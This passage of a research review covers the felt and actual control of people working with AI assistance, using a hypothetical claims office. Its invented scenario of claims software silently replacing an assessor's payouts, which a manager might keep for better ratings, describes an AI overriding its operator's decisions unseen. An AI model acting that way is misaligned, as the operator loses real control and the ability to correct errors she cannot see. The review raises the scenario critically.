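In the claims office, the upgrade from gathering evidence to recommending crosses neither boundary. The upgrade to automatic payment crosses both, because it skips the stage at which the AI prepares a payment and the assessor approves it. If assessors are like these developers, they should resist the second upgrade much more than the first. The survey recorded only what people said they would accept, so it can't show how assessors would react after an upgrade. Its 448 respondents came from 8,000 developers the researchers emailed, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to write a usable answer.

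### What people pay to decide for themselves

Economists have tried to measure the value of control by seeing what people give up for it. But someone may keep a decision simply because she expects to decide better. To account for this, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, first found the point at which people who held a decision right were indifferent between using it and delegating it. They then had the same people value the two resulting gambles with no decision right attached. If people valued the gamble from delegating more, the difference had to be the value they placed on the decision right itself. The large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond their practical benefits.

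Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, had people bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. If participants had cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions, based on their own estimates of the chances. They actually did so in 64.9%, and the average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15% of the expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

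The working-paper version by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) reports a smaller gap, 59.9% against 56.3%. Each participant looked at ten of her own questions and ten of her partner's for 15 seconds each, and estimated the chance of a correct answer to each. She learned only afterward that she would choose ten times between winning $20 if she got a certain question right and winning $20 if her partner did. She saw her earlier estimates while choosing, which let the researchers separate a preference for control from overconfidence.

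Participants mostly paid for control when it cost them little. When their two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with a predicted 53.8%. The average premium of 8 to 15% describes few of them. Of the 69 who chose consistently enough to classify, the stricter of two methods found no premium for 45, a positive one for 18, and a negative one for 6, meaning those 6 gave up money to avoid depending on themselves.

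Neither experiment compared gaining control with losing it. Bartling and colleagues' participants started with the decision right, so the value they placed on it may partly reflect reluctance to give it up. Owens and colleagues' participants started with neither bet. A small change to the quiz would allow the comparison. One group would start with the bet on their own question and could swap it for the bet on their partner's, while another would start with the partner's and could swap it for their own.

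Suppose people in the first group give up their own question only if the partner's chance is at least 10 points better, and people in the second group switch to their own question if its chance is at most 4 points worse. Control then looks more than twice as valuable to those who would lose it. But people are often reluctant to swap anything they have been given, so a third group should swap one partner's question for another partner's. If that group requires a 3-point improvement, the reluctance to swap explains the whole difference, and control is worth 7 points in both of the other groups (10 − 3 and 4 + 3).

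### Choosing between an algorithm and an expert

The partners in those experiments were human. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) studied the value of control when people choose between an algorithm and a human expert. About 210 people took part in each of its three experiments. The algorithm and the expert could each either advise, leaving the participant the final say, or decide without the participant's influence. Each also had a better or worse expected outcome. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

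The table gives the share of the variation in preferences that each feature explained. In each cell, the first figure is for the algorithm's features and the second is for the expert's.

| Experiment | Better outcome | Final say |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 25.5%, 20.1% | 1.4%, 2.0% |
| Investment of a real £1 | 24.8%, 21.4% | 0.5%, 0.0% |
| Imagined dating service | 10.1%, 7.5% | 14.8%, 13.3% |

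With investments, people chose mainly by the promised return, and who had the final say had no significant effect when real money was at stake. With dating, the final say mattered more than the accuracy of the match. These shares also depend on how much the offers differed. The promised returns were 3% and 21%, a gap that would outweigh most other considerations. If they had been 10% and 11%, the final say would probably have explained more of people's choices.

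The dating results look asymmetric. When the expert did not offer people the final say, gaining it over the algorithm raised their average preference for the algorithm by 2.44 points, from 3.11 to 5.55. When the expert did offer it, losing it over the algorithm lowered that average by only 0.88 points, from 3.10 to 2.22.

For the expert, the same four averages show the reverse, a shift of 0.89 when the final say is added and 2.45 when it is removed. If people simply minded losing control more than they liked gaining it, removing the final say would have had the larger effect for both the AI and the expert. More likely, people leaned towards the expert whenever the two offered equal control, so the average started nearer the expert's end of the scale and had less room to move further that way. The participants also read about fixed offers, so none of them had a final say and then lost it.

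### When the work stops feeling like one's own

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whoever legally owns it. People feel it about a thing, such as a song or a finished claim, while the sense of agency is about performing an action. People often feel more ownership of things they have worked hard on, so an AI that saves them effort may weaken that feeling.

*Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* (He, 2026) describes an experiment in which 162 students each had 20 minutes to make a 30-second piece of music at one of three levels of AI involvement. At the low level, the AI suggested chords or short continuations. At the medium level, it wrote motifs, rhythms or phrases for the students to rework. At the high level, it wrote the whole piece and the students could make one small edit. Half the students had at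 least six years of musical training, and the others had no more than two. After making the piece, each student rated effort, ownership and agency from 1 to 7.

| Group | Agency, low | Agency, medium | Agency, high | G | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 4.96 | 4.48 | 3.92 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Experts | 5.18 | 4.63 | 3.45 | 0.55 | 1.18 |

Unlike the readers in the legal study, these students had used an AI and were rating their own agency. Novices' loss and gain were almost equal, whereas experts' loss was about twice their gain. But with 27 students in each cell, the 95% interval for the experts' loss minus gain (L − G) runs from about −0.2 to 1.4, so the true difference could be zero. The second step also removed nearly all of the students' editing, so it was arguably the larger step.

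A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through intermediate variables. The proposed chain is that more automation reduces effort, which reduces ownership, which reduces agency. Among novices, each step up in automation was associated with 0.47 points less effort, each point of effort with 0.37 points more ownership, and each point of ownership with 0.49 points more agency. Multiplying the three gives −0.47 × 0.37 × 0.49 ≈ −0.09, close to the −0.08 that He reports for this chain. The figure for experts is −0.15. The effect through ownership alone is −0.14 for novices and −0.23 for experts.

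These calculations don't establish the order of events. The experiment randomly assigned the automation level, but not effort, ownership or agency, all of which students rated in the same sitting. Feeling in control may have led students to regard the music as theirs, rather than the reverse. Or doing more of the composing may have raised both ratings separately. He acknowledges that the result shows a statistically consistent pathway but does not prove the psychological process. An experiment could test the order by changing ownership alone, for example by telling some students that their piece would appear under their name and others that it would appear under the software's.

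The analysis can't explain an asymmetry because it fits a single slope for automation, which assumes that the step from low to medium has the same effect as the step from medium to high.

If ownership contributes to agency, it might also delay the effect of a change in the AI's role. An assessor may still regard a claim as hers if she did most of the work before the AI's role grew. She may never feel that way about a claim she takes over half-finished when the AI's role shrinks. G and L would then both start small and grow as new claims replaced the old ones. No known study has followed operators long enough to see whether this happens.

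### Who takes the blame

An assessor may lose control over a decision and still feel responsible for it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with a total of 1,801 participants. They read about a bank lending team, made up of either two people or a person and an AI, that had made a mistake such as discriminating against applicants. The story did not show which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two members using sliders from 0 to 100.

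In three of the studies, some or all of the participants imagined being on the team, and they took more responsibility with an AI teammate than with a human one (47.8 vs. 40.8, 58.9 vs. 48.5 and 55.6 vs. 45.3). People who judged the team from outside also assigned more responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI. In the second study, how autonomous the teammates seemed statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point difference in responsibility. In the fourth, how much of a mind the teammate seemed to have did not explain the effect.

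The sliders make this hard to interpret, because any responsibility that participants withheld from the teammate went to the human. Someone who thinks software can't be responsible for anything would move the slider towards herself without feeling any guiltier. Separate ratings for the person and the AI, as in the legal study, would avoid this problem. The researchers also didn't preregister the studies, and they varied who the teammate was rather than how much the AI did.

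Still, perceived autonomy suggests that an assessor's share of responsibility would fall more if an AI went from recommending to paying claims than it would rise if the AI's role shrank instead. An AI that only recommends has little freedom to act, so the assessor already has most of the responsibility, whereas one that pays claims looks more autonomous. The legal study doesn't fit this prediction, because the reviewer's perceived responsibility fell more at the earlier step, but the AI in that study never gained the power to act alone.

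### When the operator didn't want control back

The discussion so far treats the AI's stepping back as a gain, but the assessor also loses help. Suppose that help is worth one point on the earlier scale, where she rates her control at 8, 6 or 4. If the AI steps back, she gains two points of control (1.84) and loses one of help (−2.25), for a total of −0.41. If it steps in, she loses two points of control (−4.14) and gains one of help (1.00), for a total of −3.14. Both totals are negative, so she dislikes both changes, even the one that gives her more control.

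Some people prefer less control, as the six participants with a negative premium show. Choudhuri and colleagues also found that developers were more willing to let AI make decisions on demanding tasks. An assessor with 40 claims to finish by Friday may feel burdened when the AI stops making recommendations, and abandoned if it stops on the hardest claims because its confidence is low. No known study has measured whether she would feel abandoned, so that part is a guess.

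Feeling burdened need not reduce an assessor's sense of agency. In the music study, experts at the medium level reported more effort than those at the high level (4.38 against 3.28) and also more agency (4.63 against 3.45). If the same holds for claims, an assessor could complain about the extra work and still rate her control higher, so a researcher who asked only whether she liked the change would get the direction of G wrong. Her agency might fall, though, if she could no longer do the work well, for instance because she had forgotten how to value water damage. Researchers could separate the effects of burden and lost skill by reducing some assessors' caseloads when the AI's part shrinks and retraining others. A lighter caseload should relieve the burden, but it would help much less with lost skill.

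## Does feeling more in control mean having more control or deciding better?

An assessor who rates her control higher after a change in her AI may not have gained any, because felt control and actual control can move in opposite directions. These invented cases from the claims office cover the four combinations:

| Felt control | Actual control | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The AI stops paying claims by itself, and the assessor decides each one again. |
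| Rises | Falls | The software silently replaces payouts that it classes as mistakes. Complaints drop, and she thinks she has got better at the job. |
| Falls | Rises | The company switches those corrections off. Every payout she enters now stands, mistakes included, and she feels that the work is getting away from her. |
| Falls | Falls | The AI starts paying claims by itself, and she can only veto a payment before the end of the day. |

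A company that relied on ratings would misjudge both the silent corrections and their removal. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* reports a laboratory comparison similar to the removal. People felt less in control without help than with 33% automation, even though the cursor followed only their own movements when they had no help.

### Help that people took for their own control

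In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), a computer silently corrected people playing the dot-steering game. Seventeen students used two keys to steer a dot into a square. Each press turned the dot by 10 degrees after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half the trials, if the dot was already heading within 90 degrees of the square, the computer ignored any press that would have turned it away. After each trial, participants rated their control over the dot from 1 to 9.

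| Delay | Presses ignored with help | Effect of help on time taken | Effect of help on rated control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | Not significant | Not significant |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Shorter | Higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | Shorter | Higher |

Participants felt more in control only where the computer's help improved their performance. At the longest delay, they felt more in control even though the computer discarded half of their key presses. Wen and colleagues put the average loss of actual control at about 42%. They had warned participants that the dot would sometimes respond late or not follow their commands, but only one participant noticed that many commands had no effect while the dot was heading for the square.

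The share of ignored presses is a rough measure of lost control. Everyone in the game wanted to reach the square, so ignoring a wrong press helped them get there. Someone who tried to steer past the square would have quickly found that she couldn't. The assessor whom the software silently corrects is in the same position. She has no reason to notice the corrections until she tries to pay a claim that the software classes as a mistake and finds that she can't.

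### Why a rating taken afterwards can mislead

In Wen and colleagues' statistical model, the help had no direct effect on ratings (a coefficient of 0.00) but had a small positive effect through better performance (0.13). They acknowledge that the model can't show that performance caused the ratings, because they measured both without controlling either.

Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, came closer to isolating the effect of the outcome. Their participants also steered a dot to a square, but the square switched unpredictably between white and blue, and its colour when the dot arrived decided whether the trial succeeded. Successful and failed trials were therefore almost identical until the end. People still reported more control after the successes, so the result must have changed how they judged the steering they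 had already done.

This can make a loss of control look like a gain, and vice versa. Suppose the assessor rates her control at 6, and the software then starts correcting her payouts. The corrections she notices take two points off her rating, but better results add two and a half, so she now gives 6.5. L is −0.5, and her manager concludes that the AI's corrections have given her more control. When the corrections stop, her rating drops back to 6, and the manager concludes that restoring her authority reduced her control.

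Asking for the rating before she learns the result would remove some of this error, but not all of it, because people can often see how well they are doing while they work, as they could in the dot game. The company also needs a measure of actual control that doesn't depend on what she feels.

One way to get it is to find claims on which two assessors disagree and give each claim to one of them at random. If the company pays 90% of these claims when they go to the assessor who would pay, and 60% when they go to the one who would refuse, then

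actual control = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30

The figure would be 1 if there were no corrections. A figure of 0 would mean that it made no difference who handled the claim. Disputed claims are necessary because an AI that ignored both assessors would still appear to follow them whenever all three agreed.

### Agency and risk-taking

Chen and Zhang measured risk-taking with a game in which each pump of a simulated balloon earned a small sum, and people lost everything they had earned on a balloon if it burst before they stopped. In the first experiment, which took no agency ratings, 55 people stopped after an average of 17.0 pumps when they pumped by hand and 14.8 when the computer pumped for them. (These averages leave out the balloons that burst.)

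In the second experiment, with 43 people, the computer did all the pumping and the participant always decided when to stop. Only the start differed between the four levels:

| Automation | Who starts the pumping | Felt control (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | The participant, with any key at any time | 5.12 |
| Low | The participant at any time, with a key the computer names | 4.58 |
| Medium | The participant, with a key and at a moment the computer names | 4.10 |
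| High | The computer | 3.77 |

At every level, people chose when to stop, and that choice determined how much they won. Their control over the outcome therefore stayed about the same, while their felt control fell by 1.35 points. They also stopped a little sooner, after 21.7 pumps at the low level, 21.2 at the medium and 20.5 at the high.

Whether that caution was a mistake depends on the balloons. In the first experiment, each balloon would burst at a random point between the 2nd and the 45th pump. If all those points were equally likely, someone who planned to stop after n pumps would win on average

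n(45 − n)/44

times the value of one pump. This is highest at 22 or 23 pumps, where it is 11.5. It is 10.8 at 17 pumps and 10.2 at 14.8, so people were too cautious in both conditions, and automation cost them roughly another 6%. The same calculation for the second experiment puts the best stopping point at 32 pumps and the cost of moving from the low to the high level at about 3%.

In this game, people were more cautious when they felt less in control, and so decided slightly worse. If the balloons had tended to burst much sooner, the same caution would have earned them more money. Similarly, an assessor who feels less in control and becomes more careful about paying will decide better if she used to pay too readily, and worse if she used to refuse too often.

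It is also doubtful that the feeling of control caused the caution. People rated their control after seeing how each balloon ended, and the analysis linking agency to risk-taking used only the balloons that did not burst. Someone who has just banked a large sum may feel more in control because of it, as successful participants did in Oishi and colleagues' study. From low automation to none, felt control rose another half a point, but risk-taking did not change significantly.

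The third experiment varied the reliability of a warning that flashed when a balloon was about halfway to bursting. The warning appeared for 80%, 50% or 20% of the balloons. With the most reliable version, the 51 participants felt most in control (3.91, against 3.72 and 3.46) and pumped most (37.4 times, against 34.6 and 32.5). Chen and Zhang estimate that only about a fifth of the effect on pumping (0.55 of 2.69) went through the sense of agency. The information in the warning can explain the rest, since anyone who knows that a balloon is only halfway to bursting can safely pump for longer.

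### More binding with worse help

In the experiment where people avoided a cloud of moving dots, Vantrepotte and colleagues also varied the system's reliability and found the opposite for temporal binding. The system was sometimes worse than the participants at judging the direction of the dots, sometimes about as good and sometimes better. The table gives averages for the 34 people in the analysis. A more negative error means the gap between keypress and sound seemed shorter.

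| System's reliability | Error in judged interval (ms) | Correct choices | Rated usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −159 | 78.3% | 45 |
| Medium | −146 | 79.9% | 55 |
| High | −127 | 83.2% | 67 |

If a shorter interval means more agency, people felt most in control with the system they found least useful and made the most mistakes with. Vantrepotte and colleagues think that people make more mental effort when they can't rely on the help, and that binding reflects this effort. In support of this, reliability changed the intervals only when the system displayed how confident it was, which would help people see when effort was needed.

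The interval estimates are weak evidence about felt control, though. They are raw errors with no passive baseline, a practice Kong and colleagues warn against, and participants could choose from only three answers. The gap also seemed slightly shorter when the computer had picked the arrow than when people picked it themselves (−151 against −137, p = 0.053), which is the opposite of what a measure of agency should show.

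Chen and Zhang argue that their result conflicts with Vantrepotte and colleagues' because a system that misses dangers affects agency differently from one that raises false alarms. They may be right, but that distinction hardly applies to Vantrepotte and colleagues' system, which chose between left and right. A simpler explanation is that Chen and Zhang collected ratings while Vantrepotte and colleagues measured binding, and the two measures often disagree. Vantrepotte and colleagues left out ratings because they worried that people who had just reported feeling in control would call the system more acceptable.

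### Responsibility in a simulated battle

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, had 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators in a task where a wrong decision would kill people. On a grid of 2,500 cells, 100 light cells each stood for ten allied soldiers, and on two-thirds of the trials a white cell marked an enemy. If the cadet held fire, the enemy would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy but would probably also kill any allies within five cells of him. Depending on the condition, the cadets worked alone, received processed information about enemies and risks, or received both that information and a recommendation.

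*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) tested cadets in the same role with no AI support, an aggressive AI or a conservative AI. The AI influenced the cadets' decisions in morally difficult cases. Binding was stronger in those cases than in easy ones, and the cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI.

The rise in binding comes from comparing hard cases with easy ones, while the fall in responsibility comes from comparing work with an AI to work without one. Together, then, these results don't show that the AIs strengthened binding while weakening responsibility. The cadets also rated their responsibility, not how much control they felt.

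The study does show why an operator's reported responsibility is a poor guide to the quality of her decisions. The cadets reported less responsibility with each AI, although the two AIs had opposite tendencies. If each AI shifted the cadets' decisions toward its own tendency, then by any single standard, such as the fewest allied deaths, at least one of them probably made the decisions worse. A company couldn't tell which one from the lower responsibility ratings alone.

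### Learning from one's own choices

An AI that chooses for people may also change how much they learn. In an online experiment that Kaiser, Giersiepen and colleagues report in *Agency and Adaptation*, 141 people worked alongside an AI avatar on a task with monetary wins and losses. The participant or the avatar made each choice, and either could receive the money.

When participants had made the choice themselves, they confirmed the result faster. They were also more likely to repeat a choice that had won and to change one that had lost. This difference appeared whether the money went to the participant or to the AI, so people caring more about their own winnings can't fully explain it.

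Kaiser and colleagues manipulated who made the choice. They call this factor "self-agency", but it is actual control in the sense used here. They report no ratings of felt control, so the experiment supports letting operators make choices but doesn't show that feeling more in control would improve learning if the AI still made the choices.

Reacting more to wins and losses isn't always better, either. Suppose one option wins 80% of the time and the other 20%. Someone who always stays after a win and switches after a loss will pick the better option 80% of the time and win 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If she ignored the losses and always picked the better option, she would win 80% of the time. An assessor who changed her approach after every successful appeal would make the same mistake, since appeals will always overturn a few sound decisions.

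### What stepping back can cost

People can feel more agency when they lose a machine's help, even as their performance falls. This happened in two 2025 studies, one using a stylus (Inui and Ryu) and the other a robot arm (Collier and colleagues). Both studies tested movements, where people can see an error as it happens. An error in a decision may stay hidden, and then the operator feels in control without the disappointment that would have weakened that feeling.

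Working without reliable AI help probably reduces accuracy most on hard cases. In the dot-cloud experiment, reliable help made a significant difference to accuracy only when the dots were difficult to judge. If claims are similar, an assessor who gets the easy ones right with or without the AI will make most of her extra errors without it on the disputed and expensive ones.

Extra work also reduces output. Suppose the assessor takes 10 minutes per claim with recommendations and gets 90% right, and takes 14 minutes without them and gets 85% right. In an eight-hour day without recommendations, she settles 34 claims instead of 48, and 29 correctly instead of 43, though her rating of control might rise by a point. If the company still expects 48, she will have to hurry, and her accuracy will probably fall below 85%.

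Reducing the AI's part in a decision does less harm when its help had made the operator careless. The usual evidence for this is an older field experiment in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to pick candidates for a software job, judging each of 44 résumés by mathematical ability alone. He knew the right answers because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills. Recruiters worked with an AI that was always right, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI, and they knew which they had.

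Those with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, followed the advice more often and were less accurate. Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which people check a case only when they are still unsure enough after seeing the AI's signal for checking to be worth the effort. With a better AI, they are unsure less often, so they check less and miss more of its remaining mistakes.

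From the published regression results, Collins (2024) estimates in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The results with the two AIs differ by one percentage point, and the difference was statistically significant only on a scale that also counted how confident recruiters were. The instructions also said that the better AI had performed "very well" and the weaker one "well", so the wording may have made people relax, whether or not the accuracy figure did.

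Collins concludes from the same numbers that recruiters did more harm than good when they overrode the better AI. Its recommendations were right 85% of the time, but the recruiters' final decisions were right 74.4% of the time. Since each decision was a yes or a no, every override turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The harmful overrides must therefore have outnumbered the helpful ones by 10.6 per 100 applications, or more than three in the 32 that each recruiter judged in the main part of the experiment.

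This also undermines the model, which assumes that people who make the effort always get the answer right. Recruiters working alone got more than a quarter wrong, so they did worse when they exercised more control over the 85%-accurate AI, however alert it made them. The main outcomes didn't include felt agency, so it is unknown whether the recruiters who overrode the AI most also felt most in control. If they did, feeling more in control would have accompanied worse decisions in a real professional task.

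### Should felt agency be a goal in itself?

Someone could accept all of this and still think that felt agency deserves protection for its own sake. People spend much of their lives at work, and feeling in control of what they do there is part of a good life. On this view, if two versions of the claims system led to the same decisions, workload and actual control, the company should choose the one in which assessors feel more in control. That conclusion is hard to dispute, since the choice would leave nobody worse off.

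The participants who gave up money to keep control were paying for a real choice, so those experiments don't show that the feeling of control alone is worth some loss of accuracy. Testing that would require offering people a button that does nothing, telling them so, and seeing whether they still pay to press it. Some might, since knowing the truth doesn't always destroy the feeling. In a later study, help in the dot game still boosted the feeling among people who knew about the help.

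*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which people divided money between themselves and a recipient and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less. Generous people were more likely to involve the AI, so a difference in character doesn't readily explain the smaller gifts. The proposed explanation is that people found it easier to be selfish when some of the responsibility shifted to the AI. If so, operators who feel responsible may treat the people affected by their decisions better. That would also be a practical reason to preserve the feeling of responsibility, but only where it has this effect.

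The main argument against making felt agency a target is that the easiest way to raise it may be to mislead people. Wen and colleagues suggest that automation would probably strengthen the sense of agency if it improved performance without the operator noticing. A manager with a bonus for high control ratings could therefore leave the silent corrections on. The assessor would then sign for payouts she hadn't determined and take the blame when one was wrong. She also couldn't object to a bad correction, because she wouldn't know about it.

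It also matters who is worse off when an operator feels more in control but decides less well. If an amateur composer turns down an AI's help and writes a weaker song, she is the one worse off, and it is up to her whether the sense of having written it is worth that. When the assessor makes more mistakes because her AI does less, the harm falls largely on households with wet floors, who never agreed to this and gain nothing from her feeling more in control.

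## How should adjustable assistance be designed?

Suppose the insurance company adds a switch to its claims system that sets whether the AI gathers evidence, recommends a payout or decides unless someone stops it. The company has to choose which setting assessors start on, how big each step is, who can start a change, when changes happen, how the system announces them and how people can undo them. A few experiments have varied choices like these, but they took place in games and a driving simulator and mostly measured performance, preferences or opinions of the AI. No known experiment has varied one of these choices in AI-assisted decisions and measured operators' sense of agency before and after the change, so most advice for the claims office is inferred rather than tested.

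### Is it worth changing the level at all?

An adjustable system is harder to build and to learn than a fixed one, so it should have some advantage over a fixed one. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) compared the two in an office game. A player and a robot sorted books and filed documents on opposite sides of a counter, and each could do things that the other couldn't. Four versions of the robot each kept to one level of autonomy. The first waited for commands, the second asked what to do, the third suggested its next action and the fourth acted without asking. A fifth version followed rules for switching between these levels. For example, it brought the player a label if it was confident about which colour they needed, and asked if it was unsure. Its choice of level also depended on how much harm a failure would do, what the player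 seemed to be doing, whether the player or the robot was better at the task and whether the player would have to change plans.

Ten people worked with each robot, each completing three eight-minute trials. Teams with the adaptive robot scored 220 points on average, against 197 to 211 with the others. According to the abstract, performance was best with the adaptive robot, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The adaptive robot's lead over the robot that always acted was nine points, which is about one standard error even if each person's three trials are treated as independent.

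Players rated the adaptive robot as the most intelligent (3.6 out of 5, against 2.1 to 2.6 for the others), but the difference was significant only compared with the robot that waited for commands. The questionnaire covered players' opinions of the robot, not how much control they felt. It is thus unproven that adaptive autonomy improves performance in this game, and its effect on the sense of agency is untested. A company whose claims and software hardly change could reasonably keep one fixed level. An adjustable level makes more sense if the workload varies a lot or if updates make the AI better or worse.

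### Where to start and how far to move

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had people try three kinds of AI help and then asked which they preferred. The 243 participants played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In one game an adviser proposed a move that they could accept or change, in another a coach commented on a move they had drafted, and in another a delegate made the move for them and they could not veto it. Participants could also ignore the AI on any turn. When asked which they would choose for another game, 44% picked the adviser, 21% no AI, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach.

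Groups traded best when they had access to the delegate. They scored 0.084 higher than earlier groups without AI, which had scored 0.537 on a scale where 1 is the best possible result. The p-value was 0.033, or 0.10 after correction for multiple comparisons. Zhu and colleagues think the delegate did better because people often watered down the adviser's proposals but could not do this to the delegate's.

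The paper's averages suggest a different explanation. Accepted offers made with the AI's help created almost as much value with the adviser (3.20) as with the delegate (3.29). Offers that people made by hand created much more value in the delegate games (3.11) than in the adviser games (2.68), which accounts for about nine-tenths of the difference in value per trade. Perhaps the delegate's offers improved how everyone bargained, or perhaps better bargainers chose to make their offers by hand in those games. Neither effect would help an assessor working alone on a claim, so the result is a poor reason to start her with automatic payments.

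The recommending version is a sensible starting level for experienced assessors. Zhu and colleagues tested people's preference for this kind of help in a bargaining game, so its suitability for claims is an inference. New assessors might do better starting with the version that only gathers evidence. In the joint-action experiment, people who had learned the task alone reported no loss of agency when a partner joined, though practice may explain part of that. Working alone first would also show new assessors what a good decision requires, but this too is an inference.

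The best evidence on the size of steps between levels of assistance comes from driving. Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020), in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, had 16 people take back the steering of a simulated car 12 times each. Before each handover, the car drove itself for five minutes while they searched for arrows on a laptop. For the next 2, 7 or 15 seconds they steered with strong lane-keeping help, with help only when they drifted out of the lane, or with no help. They then had to change lanes, sometimes with another car in the blind spot. The crash rate after 15 seconds was 50% lower than after 2 seconds and 32.5% lower than after 7.

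Maggi and colleagues interpret their results as support for gradual handovers. But some drivers had full control of the steering from the start of the interval, so part of the benefit may have come from having time to look around. The recommendation to give people time before their first difficult task has been tested in driving. For the claims office, it suggests that an assessor who has just lost the AI's recommendations should get a few days of easy claims before a disputed one.

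Reducing an assessor's control in small steps is not always kinder. If her sense of agency depends only on the AI's current level, she loses three points in a fall from 7 to 4 whether it happens in one step or three. Small steps may also escape notice. The drivers rated their authority over the steering at about 5 out of 7 on average, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the kinds of help, even though strong lane-keeping gave them less actual authority. A company could therefore take away much of an assessor's actual control through a series of changes that she doesn't notice.

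Still, smaller steps let people stop partway. The company could add a stage between recommending and deciding, in which the AI prepares each payment and the assessor approves it. Most of the Microsoft developers in Choudhuri and colleagues' survey accepted this kind of arrangement. No one has tested whether it would reduce the loss of agency.

### Who starts a change, and when

In Maggi and colleagues' trials, either the car asked the driver to take over or the driver took over without being asked. Drivers took longer to take over when they weren't asked (9.5 seconds on average, against 5.0), partly because they held the wheel for a while before requesting control. They also resisted help more, putting about 46% more effort into steering with strong lane-keeping than when the car had started the handover. Maggi and colleagues conclude that designers should use strong guidance only in handovers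 that the car starts.

However, the drivers didn't choose when to take over, because they had instructions to do it after 280 arrow searches. The study also reports no comparison of felt authority between the two kinds of handover. Steering behaviour therefore supports the recommendation that assistance should let go quickly when the operator takes over, but the effect of a quick release on the sense of agency is inferred. In the claims office, an assessor who switches off recommendations shouldn't keep seeing hints in the margin. If the system switches off recommendations because its accuracy has fallen, it could offer her a checklist for the first week.

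Assessors should be able to raise or lower the level of assistance themselves, since an imposed change is more likely to provoke reactance. But the system shouldn't ask them to choose a level for every claim. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), eight chess players chose before each move whether to name a type of piece and let the AI move it, or to let the AI name the type and choose the move themselves. They reported that having to choose every time was tiring.

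The chess players switched between the two arrangements in 133 of the 381 choices that the researchers analysed, mostly in slightly more critical positions. Their moves after a switch were worse by about a tenth of a pawn, whichever way they had switched. Switching may not have caused the drop, because critical positions are also harder to play. The similar drop in both directions also doesn't show that reducing and increasing the AI's part have equal effects, since neither arrangement clearly gave the AI the larger part.

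A system could predict when people want to switch, so that they don't have to choose. Nargund and colleagues trained a model to predict switches from the player's gaze, facial expression and position on the board, using a sample from every second of thinking time. It was right for 64.7% of the samples. But the players kept the same arrangement in about 65% of their choices, so a model that always predicted "no switch" would probably have done about as well. The model's predictions are far too weak to justify changing an assessor's level without asking her.

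The operator could instead set a rule in advance for when the AI steps in. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with puzzles in which people slide cars around a grid to free a red one. Of the 66 participants, 22 had no AI, 22 could press a button for help, and 22 chose at the start of each puzzle how long they could be idle before the AI made some moves for them. Each second cost one cent of a three-dollar budget, and each AI move cost five cents.

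The button and the timer led to similar performance. People rated the AI as more helpful with the timer (5.0 out of 7, against 4.1), but the difference was significant only after Luo and colleagues adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had progressed. That adjustment is doubtful, because the type of help may have influenced both. Luo and colleagues made 15 such adjusted comparisons, covering five kinds of rating, and found four significant differences, but none would remain significant after correction for the number of tests. They also say that people with the timer reported no loss of agency, but the questionnaire did not score agency separately.

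The experiment therefore suggests that a timer set by the user can work about as well as a button. People may want different arrangements, though. Of the 12 participants without AI who planned their moves systematically, 10 said they would prefer help on request, while 5 of the 9 who worked by trial and error would have liked help after failed attempts. A timer would also suit claims assessment less well than the puzzle. Participants lost money each second they spent on the puzzle, so a pause probably meant that they were thinking or stuck, whereas an assessor who pauses may be on the phone.

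The level of assistance should probably change between claims, so that it stays clear who did what on each one. The system should also avoid withdrawing its help just as a case becomes difficult, the way a Level 3 car hands control back to the driver when it meets something it can't handle. If the system's confidence is often low on disputed claims, the company could send all disputed claims to assessors from the start. These recommendations about timing are inferences.

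### Announcing a change and undoing it

People miss messages when they are busy. In the office game, players reacted to only 27% (598 of 2,181) of the questions from the robot that always asked what to do. Many said they had been concentrating on their own work, and some suggested adding sounds. Players also disliked being asked to change what they were doing. They answered 22 of the 140 such requests from the robot that always acted. The experiment didn't compare different kinds of message, but it gives good reason not to rely on a line of text at the edge of the screen, and even better reason not to treat silence as consent.

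The announcement should say what the AI will stop doing. After some handovers started by the simulated car, the strong lane-keeping lasted a few seconds and then ended. Half of the drivers held their lane less steadily with this arrangement, and Maggi and colleagues think these drivers believed the car was still in charge. On average, though, steadiness did not differ significantly between handovers started by the car and those started by the driver. A suitable message for an assessor might be: "From the next claim, you choose the payout. The AI will gather documents but will not recommend an amount or pay anyone."

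The last few words matter because, as with Bobby, the AI's ability to act may weaken her sense of agency even when the AI doesn't act. Nobody seems to have tested such a message.

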